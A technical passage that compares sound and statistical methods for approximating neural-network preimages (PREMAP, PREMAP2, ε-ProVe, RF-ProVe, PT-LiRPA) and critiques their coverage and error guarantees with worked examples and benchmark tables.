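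The approach fails for images because a box over 784 inputs has $2^{784}$ corners before any other inequality cuts it, and computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard in general.

### Measuring with fresh points

When exact volumes are impractical to compute, the program can draw a new sample after the last round, count the points that fall in the final polytopes and report a lower confidence bound on coverage. Because this sample isn't used for tuning or deciding when to stop, the bound needs no correction for reuse or repeated checks. Checking whether a point lies in a polytope from input splitting requires only a few linear inequalities. With 1.5 million points, Hoeffding's margin at 95 per cent confidence is 0.1 percentage points. Reducing the chance of error from one in 20 to one in 1,000 takes only 2.3 times as many points for the same margin.

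Estimating a coverage ratio also requires running the network on the new points and applying the confidence bound only to those whose outputs satisfy the property. If the preimage is small, most points fall outside it and can't be used, so sampling has to continue until enough fall inside.

Every point in the set provably has the property, but the claim about the set's size is statistical. The statistical methods of 2024 to 2026 also allow the set to contain some points that lack the property.

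### Dividing the inner volume by the outer

An exact inner volume proves a proportion of the box but not a coverage ratio, because the volume of the preimage remains unknown. Since PREMAP's outer approximation is at least as large as the preimage,

$$\text{coverage ratio} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{volume of the inner approximation}}{\text{volume of the outer approximation}}.$$

In the running example, one cut at zero gives the inner set $[-0.6, 0.6]$. On each half, an upper bound with slope 1 for the third neuron gives the exact boundary, so the outer set is $[-0.8, 0.8]$. This proves a coverage ratio of at least $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$ without sampling.

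Zhang and colleagues report both kinds of approximation for the same tasks. Their ratios have the same denominator, the estimated volume of the preimage, so it cancels when one ratio is divided by the other.

| Task | Inner ratio | Outer ratio | Inner divided by outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, lot 1 | 0.957 | 1.092 | 0.88 |
| Lunarlander, range $[-1, 0]$ | 0.754 | 1.068 | 0.71 |
| Cartpole, range $[-2, 0]$ | 0.755 | 1.246 | 0.61 |
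| Dubinsrejoin, range $[-0.3, 0.3]$ | 0.750 | 1.244 | 0.60 |

The last column only illustrates the calculation, since these volumes are estimates too. With exact volumes, it would contain proven lower bounds on coverage. Its values are well below the estimated coverage because the outer approximations were loose, with a target outer ratio of 1.25 for the controllers. Proving a coverage of 0.90 with an outer ratio of 1.05 would require an inner ratio of at least 0.945.

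Outer volumes can also prove that a property is false, because if the outer set fills less than a proportion $p$ of the region, so does the preimage. Zhang and colleagues write that over-approximations cannot serve sound quantitative verification, which is right for "true" answers but not for "false" ones. In the example with the constant 0.4, the same three cuts give $[-0.7, 0.7]$ as both the inner and the outer set, which disproves the property with $p = 0.705$ at once. Running the two approximations together would often turn an "unknown" from input splitting into a "false".

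### How fast box splitting converges

Zhang and colleagues claim completeness only for neuron splitting, but the approximation from box splitting also approaches the full preimage if the boxes keep shrinking in every direction. It can miss volume only in boxes that touch a surface where some neuron changes sign.

The number of boxes of side $s$ in $d$ dimensions that touch the surfaces is at most proportional to $s^{-(d-1)}$. Each has volume $s^d$, so the missing volume is at most a constant times $s$ and shrinks to zero as $s$ does. Halving this bound requires halving $s$, which multiplies the number of such boxes by $2^{d-1}$, or 8 for the four inputs of Cartpole and 128 for the eight inputs of Dubinsrejoin.

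The limit is pessimistic because it counts every box that touches a surface as entirely uncovered. The earlier estimate, in which the missing volume shrinks like $s^2$, is probably more accurate near full coverage. A user can't predict the number of rounds from either, because the constants depend on the area and position of the surfaces, which are unknown in advance and can grow quickly with the number of neurons.

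PREMAP's loop may not shrink every box. If no sample points fall in the part of the preimage that a box's approximation misses, that box gets priority zero, and the loop won't split it while any other box has a positive priority. When several inputs tie, the rule for choosing which one to split can also keep picking an irrelevant one. Occasionally splitting the largest box along its widest side would guarantee convergence, but convergence could still be too slow to be useful.

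### Skipped branches

With neuron splitting, the method is complete only if the program processes every branch that contains inputs, but PREMAP2 skips any branch without sample points. If the parent region has 10,000 independent points, a skipped branch probably holds less than 0.03 per cent of that region. With 100 points, the limit is about 3 per cent.

These losses can accumulate over successive splits. If every region loses 0.03 per cent of its volume at each level of the tree, the whole box loses about 0.3 per cent after ten levels. With 100 points per region, a loss of 3 per cent at each level would remove about a quarter of the box after ten levels. Actual losses should be much smaller, since many skipped branches are truly empty.

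The reported coverage does not reflect any preimage volume lost by skipping branches. Björklund and colleagues estimate both the certified volume and the preimage volume by summing over the regions on the program's list, which leaves skipped branches out of both sums. Skipping branches also makes a "false" answer unreliable, because the union of the remaining polytopes may be smaller than the preimage even after every neuron has a fixed sign. The program could restore completeness by saving the skipped branches and processing them before it answers "false".

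### Rounding errors

All the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the programs compute with rounded numbers. If rounding raises a lower bound slightly above its true value, the polytope may include a thin layer of points without the property. Björklund and colleagues mention one such difficulty, which arises when PREMAP2 passes a sign condition back to earlier layers and divides by coefficients that may be close to zero. They add padding around zero, which protects only this step and makes the bounds slightly looser.

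A more general safeguard is to round every operation in the safe direction, so that rounding can only make lower bounds lower. A less demanding one is to require the computed bound to exceed a small positive margin. This removes a thin layer from each polytope, and the result is proven only if the margin is larger than the accumulated rounding error.

Qhull also rounds its volumes, so even an "exact" volume has a small error. For VCAS, the computed volume exceeds the target by 0.8 percentage points, which should be far more than that error. A computed volume of 90.0 per cent would need more decimal places and a bound on the rounding error to prove a proportion of 0.9.

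## Statistical guarantees in place of soundness, 2024 to 2026

PREMAP and similar methods use a lot of computation to ensure that every returned point has the property, but they only estimate coverage. Since 2024, Marzari and colleagues at the University of Verona have argued that a small, bounded share of wrong points is often acceptable. They object that the existing methods have no theoretical bound on coverage and have to check it by sampling as they run, on top of computing sound bounds for every region.

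The statistical version of the task takes a coverage target $c$, an error limit $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned boxes must contain at least a share $c$ of the preimage, and at most a share $\epsilon$ of the boxes' volume may lie outside it. The boxes are not an under-approximation, since they can extend beyond the preimage.

### How many clean samples a box needs

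Draw $n$ random points from a box and run the network on each. If less than a share $R$ of the box has the property, the chance that all $n$ points have it is below $R^n$. Setting $R^n = \delta$ gives the sample size

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

The Verona group takes this bound from Samuel Wilks's 1942 result on tolerance limits. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $R = 0.995$, it requires 1,379 points, regardless of the network or its number of inputs.

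In the running example, the preimage is $[-0.8, 0.8]$. Just under 0.5 per cent of the box $[0, 0.804]$ lies outside the preimage, and this box passes the test about once in 1,000 attempts. For the box $[0, 0.801]$, the share outside is 0.12 per cent, which the error limit allows, and the box passes about 18 per cent of the time.

The probability $\delta$ describes how often the test passes a box that falls short of the required level, not what fraction of the passing boxes fall short. If a program tests 100,000 boxes that all fall just short of 99.5 per cent, about 100 will pass, all of them wrongly.

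A region with 0.5% of a box's volume can also extend far into the box. In eight dimensions, a smaller box in one corner with that volume can span $0.005^{1/8} \approx 0.52$ of the full box's width in every dimension.

### ε-ProVe

In 2024, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, introduced a method called ε-ProVe that needs no linear bounds. It starts with the whole input box and repeats these steps:

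1. Draw $n$ random points from a box and record the lowest and highest value of $g$.
2. If the lowest value is at least zero, accept the box.
3. If the highest value is below zero, reject the box.
4. Otherwise cut the box in half along one input and test both halves, unless the box has already reached a minimum size, in which case drop it.

With a minimum width of 0.125, the method accepts four boxes in the running example: $[0, 0.5]$, $[0.5, 0.75]$ and their mirror images. It drops the box $[0.75, 0.875]$, which contains points both inside and outside the preimage and is too small to cut. The coverage ratio is $1.5/1.6 \approx 0.94$.

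Each box tested is another chance for a mistake, so to keep the total failure probability at $\delta$ over $m$ boxes, each box needs about $\ln(\delta/m)/\ln R$ points. For 10,000 boxes that is about 3,216, and Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. Their $m$ counts only the boxes the method returns, but it should include every box tested. This matters little, because doubling $m$ adds only about 138 points per box.

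Marzari and colleagues compared ε-ProVe with an exact count on two small networks with two inputs each. ε-ProVe classed 78.5 and 43.7 per cent of the input region as safe, and the true figures were 79.1 and 44.5. It took less than half a second each time, while the exact counts took more than three hours. On an aircraft network with five inputs, it returned 2,462 boxes that filled 97.5 per cent of the input region. In a sample of a million points from that region, 99.3 per cent were safe.

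### RF-ProVe

A method that can cut only at midpoints needs many boxes to follow a boundary. RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, learns where to cut from the samples. It works as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 random points from the input box and label each one by running the network.
2. Train a set of decision trees on random resamples of these points. Each tree cuts the box along one input at a time, to separate points with the property from points without it. A path through the tree has at most five cuts.
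3. From each tree, take the final boxes that contain only points with the property.
4. Accept such a box at once if it holds at least $n$ training points. Otherwise draw $n$ new points from it, and accept it only if all of them have the property.
5. Remove boxes that lie inside other boxes, estimate the coverage, and go on to the next tree if it is below the target.

RF-ProVe takes the union of the trees' boxes, which may overlap, instead of the vote normally used in a random forest. In the running example, a tree can enclose nearly the whole preimage in one box with only two cuts, close to $-0.8$ and $0.8$.

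Marzari and colleagues compared the three methods on tasks from the PREMAP experiments, with an error limit of 0.5 per cent. The target coverage was 90 per cent for VCAS and Dubinsrejoin and 75 per cent for the other two tasks. Each table cell gives the results for PREMAP, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, in that order.

| Task | Polytopes or boxes | Coverage (%) | Error (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
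| VCAS | 15 / 122 / 15 | 90.8 / 90.5 / 90.5 | 0 / 0.02 / 0.06 | 12.8 / 0.65 / 0.3 |
| Cartpole | 66 / 72 / 22 | 75.5 / 76.5 / 76.8 | 0 / 0.27 / 0.3 | 32.4 / 2.0 / 4.5 |
| Lunarlander | 97 / 440 / 42 | 75.1 / 76.5 / 75.6 | 0 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 85.4 / 12.2 / 59 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 1,002 / 4,929 / 136 | 78.7 / 85.0 / 90.1 | 0 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 656 / 260 / 66 |

The gap is widest on Dubinsrejoin, where only RF-ProVe reached the target. ε-ProVe ran out of memory. PREMAP returned 1,002 polytopes, as it did when it hit its limit of 1,000 rounds in 2023, so it almost certainly hit that limit again. More rounds would have helped only slowly. Zhang and colleagues had needed 677 polytopes to reach 75 per cent on this task, so the next 325 added less than four percentage points.

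The speed advantage is less consistent. On Lunarlander, RF-ProVe was only 1.4 times as fast as PREMAP and took almost five times as long as ε-ProVe.

Counting pieces understates how compact RF-ProVe's result is. Marzari and colleagues write that all the methods return boxes, but PREMAP's polytopes also have slanted sides. On Dubinsrejoin, a box takes 16 numbers to describe, while a PREMAP polytope takes 70 because it has six more inequalities of nine numbers each. RF-ProVe's result therefore takes about 2,200 numbers to describe, compared with about 70,000 for PREMAP's.

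Marzari and colleagues also ran RF-ProVe without the check in step 4. On Lunarlander the error rose from 0.3 to 3.5 per cent and the number of boxes from 42 to 190. On Dubinsrejoin the error rose from 0.3 to 3.4 per cent and the boxes from 136 to 308. The check took extra time, 66 seconds instead of 39 on Dubinsrejoin. It probably reduces the number of boxes because unreliable boxes tend to be small, and the program replaces them with larger ones from later trees. On Cartpole the check made little difference, since the error was only 0.39 per cent without it.

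### Errors across many boxes

The measured errors are all within the limit of 0.5 per cent, but the guarantee behind that limit is weaker than the theorem suggests.

Unlike ε-ProVe, RF-ProVe does not correct for the number of boxes. Marzari and colleagues report that 1,024 boxes need fewer than 1.5 million points in total, which matches 1,379 points per box. The correction would raise this to 2,761 points per box. Without it, if all 1,024 boxes fell just short of the required purity, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one passed.

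Wilks's bound assumes that the points are drawn after the box is chosen, so it does not directly apply to boxes that RF-ProVe accepts on their training points. A decision tree places its cuts to suit those points, much as PREMAP2 tunes a polytope to the same points it then uses to measure it. Random resampling also repeats points, so only about 63 per cent of the entries are distinct. If the program counts repeats, 1,379 entries contain about 870 distinct points, which support an error limit of 0.8 per cent.

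When boxes overlap, their union can have a higher error than any single box. In the running example, 0.5 per cent of the points in each of $[-0.808, 0.8]$ and $[-0.8, 0.808]$ are wrong, but 1 per cent of the points in their union are wrong. In eight dimensions, 16 boxes could share one correct core and each stick out through a different face. If 0.5 per cent of the points in each box were wrong, 7.4 per cent of the points in the union would be wrong. The theorem's proof does not account for this because it treats the sum of the boxes' volumes as the volume of their union.

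All three problems can be solved by drawing a new sample from the finished union and counting the points that lack the property. If 30 out of 10,000 lack it, the error is below about 0.41 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of how the program found the boxes.

### The coverage theorem

RF-ProVe also comes with a theorem about coverage, which is what the Verona group finds missing in PREMAP. The theorem scales the input box to side length 1 and lays a grid over it with cells of side $\xi = 2^{-D}$, where $D$ is the depth of the trees. It assumes that the preimage consists of separate boxes, each at least $k$ cells wide in every direction. The edges of such a box may cut through cells at both ends, so at least $k-2$ out of every $k$ cells across lie fully inside. With $N$ inputs, the theorem guarantees a coverage of at least

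$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^N.$$

The argument also needs about $n$ training points in every grid cell within the preimage, so the training set must have more than $n/\xi^N$ points.

For Dubinsrejoin, $N = 8$ and $D = 5$. The grid has $32^8$ cells, or about a trillion, and the theorem requires more than $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ training points. RF-ProVe used 20,000, or one for every 55 million cells.

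Even with enough points, the theorem could not support the reported coverage. If the boxes in the preimage are three cells wide, it guarantees $1/6{,}561$ of the volume. The guarantee is at most 0.60 of the volume, when the preimage fills the input box and $k = 32$.

The proof also assumes that the preimage is a finite union of boxes, which is false when the preimage has a slanted boundary. It further requires each tree to completely separate the two kinds of points with cuts along the grid. Isolating one grid cell in the interior of an eight-dimensional box takes 16 such cuts, a lower and an upper one for each input, but the trees make at most five cuts on any path.

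ε-ProVe's coverage theorem has the same factor and requires $R > 1 - \varepsilon^d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the minimum side length and $d$ the number of inputs. With $R = 0.995$ and five inputs, $\varepsilon$ must be more than 0.34. The theorem is useful only if the preimage consists of boxes at least three times that wide, which would not fit into the input box. It therefore guarantees nothing for the aircraft network above, or for any network with more inputs.

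In practice, RF-ProVe's coverage of 90.08 per cent rests on the same kind of evidence as PREMAP's figures. RF-ProVe estimates coverage from 10,000 points and stops once the estimate reaches the target. The Verona group is right that PREMAP offers no useful bound in advance, but neither do the group's own methods at the settings it used. The advantages of those methods are speed and shorter descriptions.

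Higher dimensions remain largely untested. In an appendix, Marzari and colleagues report coverage above 75 per cent and errors below 5 per cent on synthetic data with up to 30 inputs. They left out image classifiers, arguing that boxes of pixel values mean little for safety. Small preimages would be difficult for RF-ProVe, as they are for PREMAP, because few of the 20,000 points would fall inside them.

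### Sampled ranges inside the network

Sampling can also replace part of the proof while keeping the linear bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which runs up to 350,000 random inputs through the network and records the lowest and highest input to every neuron. PT-LiRPA uses these values as $l$ and $u$ in the linear relaxation, then substitutes backward as usual.

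Sampled ranges are never wider than the true ones, so the lines tend to fit more closely. In a small example with two inputs, where the lowest output is $-33$, ordinary linear bounds gave $-42$ and the sampled version gave $-34.4$.

The lines are valid only for inputs that keep every neuron within its sampled range. When a neuron's pre-activation value exceeds the sampled upper bound $u$, the upper line falls below the ReLU. If a neuron is positive only in a tiny corner of the box, the sample may miss that corner, and the program treats the neuron as inactive everywhere. Sampling can therefore make a bound wrong in PT-LiRPA, but not in PREMAP, which uses samples only to choose the slopes and cuts.

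Wilks's result limits errors to a small share of the inputs. To make a claim about every input, Marzari and colleagues widen each range by a margin calculated from the gaps between the most extreme sampled values. This step uses extreme value theory, which describes the tails of distributions. The step assumes that the tail has a particular shape and that the sample is large enough to estimate it, so the claim depends on a statistical model as well as on chance.

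The stated confidence is also hard to reconcile with the results. If each end of a range is wrong with probability $p$, the overall confidence for $m$ neurons is at least $1 - 2mp$. By this formula, 99 per cent confidence for 1,000 neurons requires $p$ to be at most 0.000005. In the paper's test on a digit classifier, however, the widened bounds became looser than ordinary ones once $p$ fell below 0.005. The formula also covers only one region, while the verifier draws new samples for every region it splits off.

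On two image benchmarks from the annual verification competition, adding PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN raised the number of cases reported as robust from 69 to 71 and from 15 to 21. These eight additional results are statistical findings, not proofs. The combination left no case undecided and took less than a third of the time. On a benchmark of aircraft networks it gave the same answers faster, and on a fourth benchmark it brought no gain.

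PT-LiRPA has so far been used for yes-or-no verification. A preimage method could use PT-LiRPA's bounds to build polytopes with slanted sides, then test each polytope with 1,379 new points, as RF-ProVe does with each box.

### Finding training examples for a safety certificate

Wrong points do no harm if a later step catches them, and running the network once on a point is enough to tell whether it is wrong. Clement and colleagues rely on this in the training method they published in October 2026 for their certificates of safe states.

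The program uses decision trees, as in RF-ProVe, to find boxes of wrongly marked states, and it checks each state it samples there before training on it. When it finds no new mistakes for a set number of rounds, it calls an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which tries to prove the certificate correct on the whole state space. If the verifier finds a mistake, the program trains on it. If the verifier cannot decide, training continues. Only this verifier can approve a certificate, so an error in the boxes cannot cause a faulty certificate to be approved.

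The table compares this method with a gradient-based search for single mistakes. The middle column gives a simulation estimate of the share of truly safe states that the finished certificate marks. Each cell lists the gradient search's result first.

| Task | Safe states marked (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9 / 97.4 | 219 / 108 |
| Unicycle | 94.3 / 94.6 | 5,793 / 1,287 |
| Racing car | none in 150 minutes / 61.6 | – / 1,729 |
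| Cart Pole | 45.9 / 45.0 | 8,326 / 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 49.0 / 69.9 | 7,955 / 1,732 |

The new method was faster on average on every task, but each average covers three random starts and the times varied widely. Its certificates were clearly larger only for the robot arm and the racing car. Clement and colleagues explain that the mistakes on Cart Pole have curved boundaries, which boxes fit poorly.

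Plain random sampling would also find mistakes across the whole space, so it was tested too. On the pendulum it needed 1,934 training rounds, compared with 1,563 using the boxes. On the robot arm it produced no certificate within 5,000 rounds, while the boxes led to one after about 2,100. This is good evidence that locating the regions helps in itself.

The final proof is about a neural network that imitates the system's motion, so it applies to the real system only as far as the imitation is accurate. In a simulator, the car completed five runs without a collision when the certificate was used to override unsafe steering, and collided in all five without this protection.

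### When every point has to be right

Björklund and colleagues prefer under-approximations because every input in one satisfies the specification. If a tenth of the preimage is left uncovered, a system can still handle those inputs cautiously, but it would accept a wrong input in the returned set as satisfying the specification. Even with an error of 0.3 per cent, a controller that acts 50 times a second would encounter a wrong state about every seven seconds if its states were spread evenly over the returned set.

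States are rarely spread evenly. A controller may spend most of its time near the boundary of the preimage, where the wrong points tend to lie, and an attacker would look for those points. The limit of 0.5 per cent covers neither case, because it restricts only the share of volume that wrong points occupy.

Weak evidence about coverage does not justify giving up soundness, because the two can be improved independently. PREMAP2 can already attach confidence intervals to its coverage estimates.

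The sound methods are also faster now than the version Marzari and colleagues tested. PREMAP2 reached 93 per cent coverage on VCAS in 0.16 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for RF-ProVe, though on different computers. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP2 still performs worse. With neuron splitting, it covered 21 per cent in ten minutes on an input range of $[-0.1, 0.1]$, while RF-ProVe covered 90 per cent in about a minute on a range three times as wide.

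Marzari and colleagues suggest combining RF-ProVe with other verification methods. A verifier could check each of the 136 boxes for Dubinsrejoin, and every box that passed would be sound. Boxes with wrong points would fail, and the program would have to shrink or split them. Shrinking quickly reduces a box's volume in eight dimensions, where shortening every edge by 1 per cent removes 7.7 per cent of the volume and shortening it by 5 per cent removes a third.
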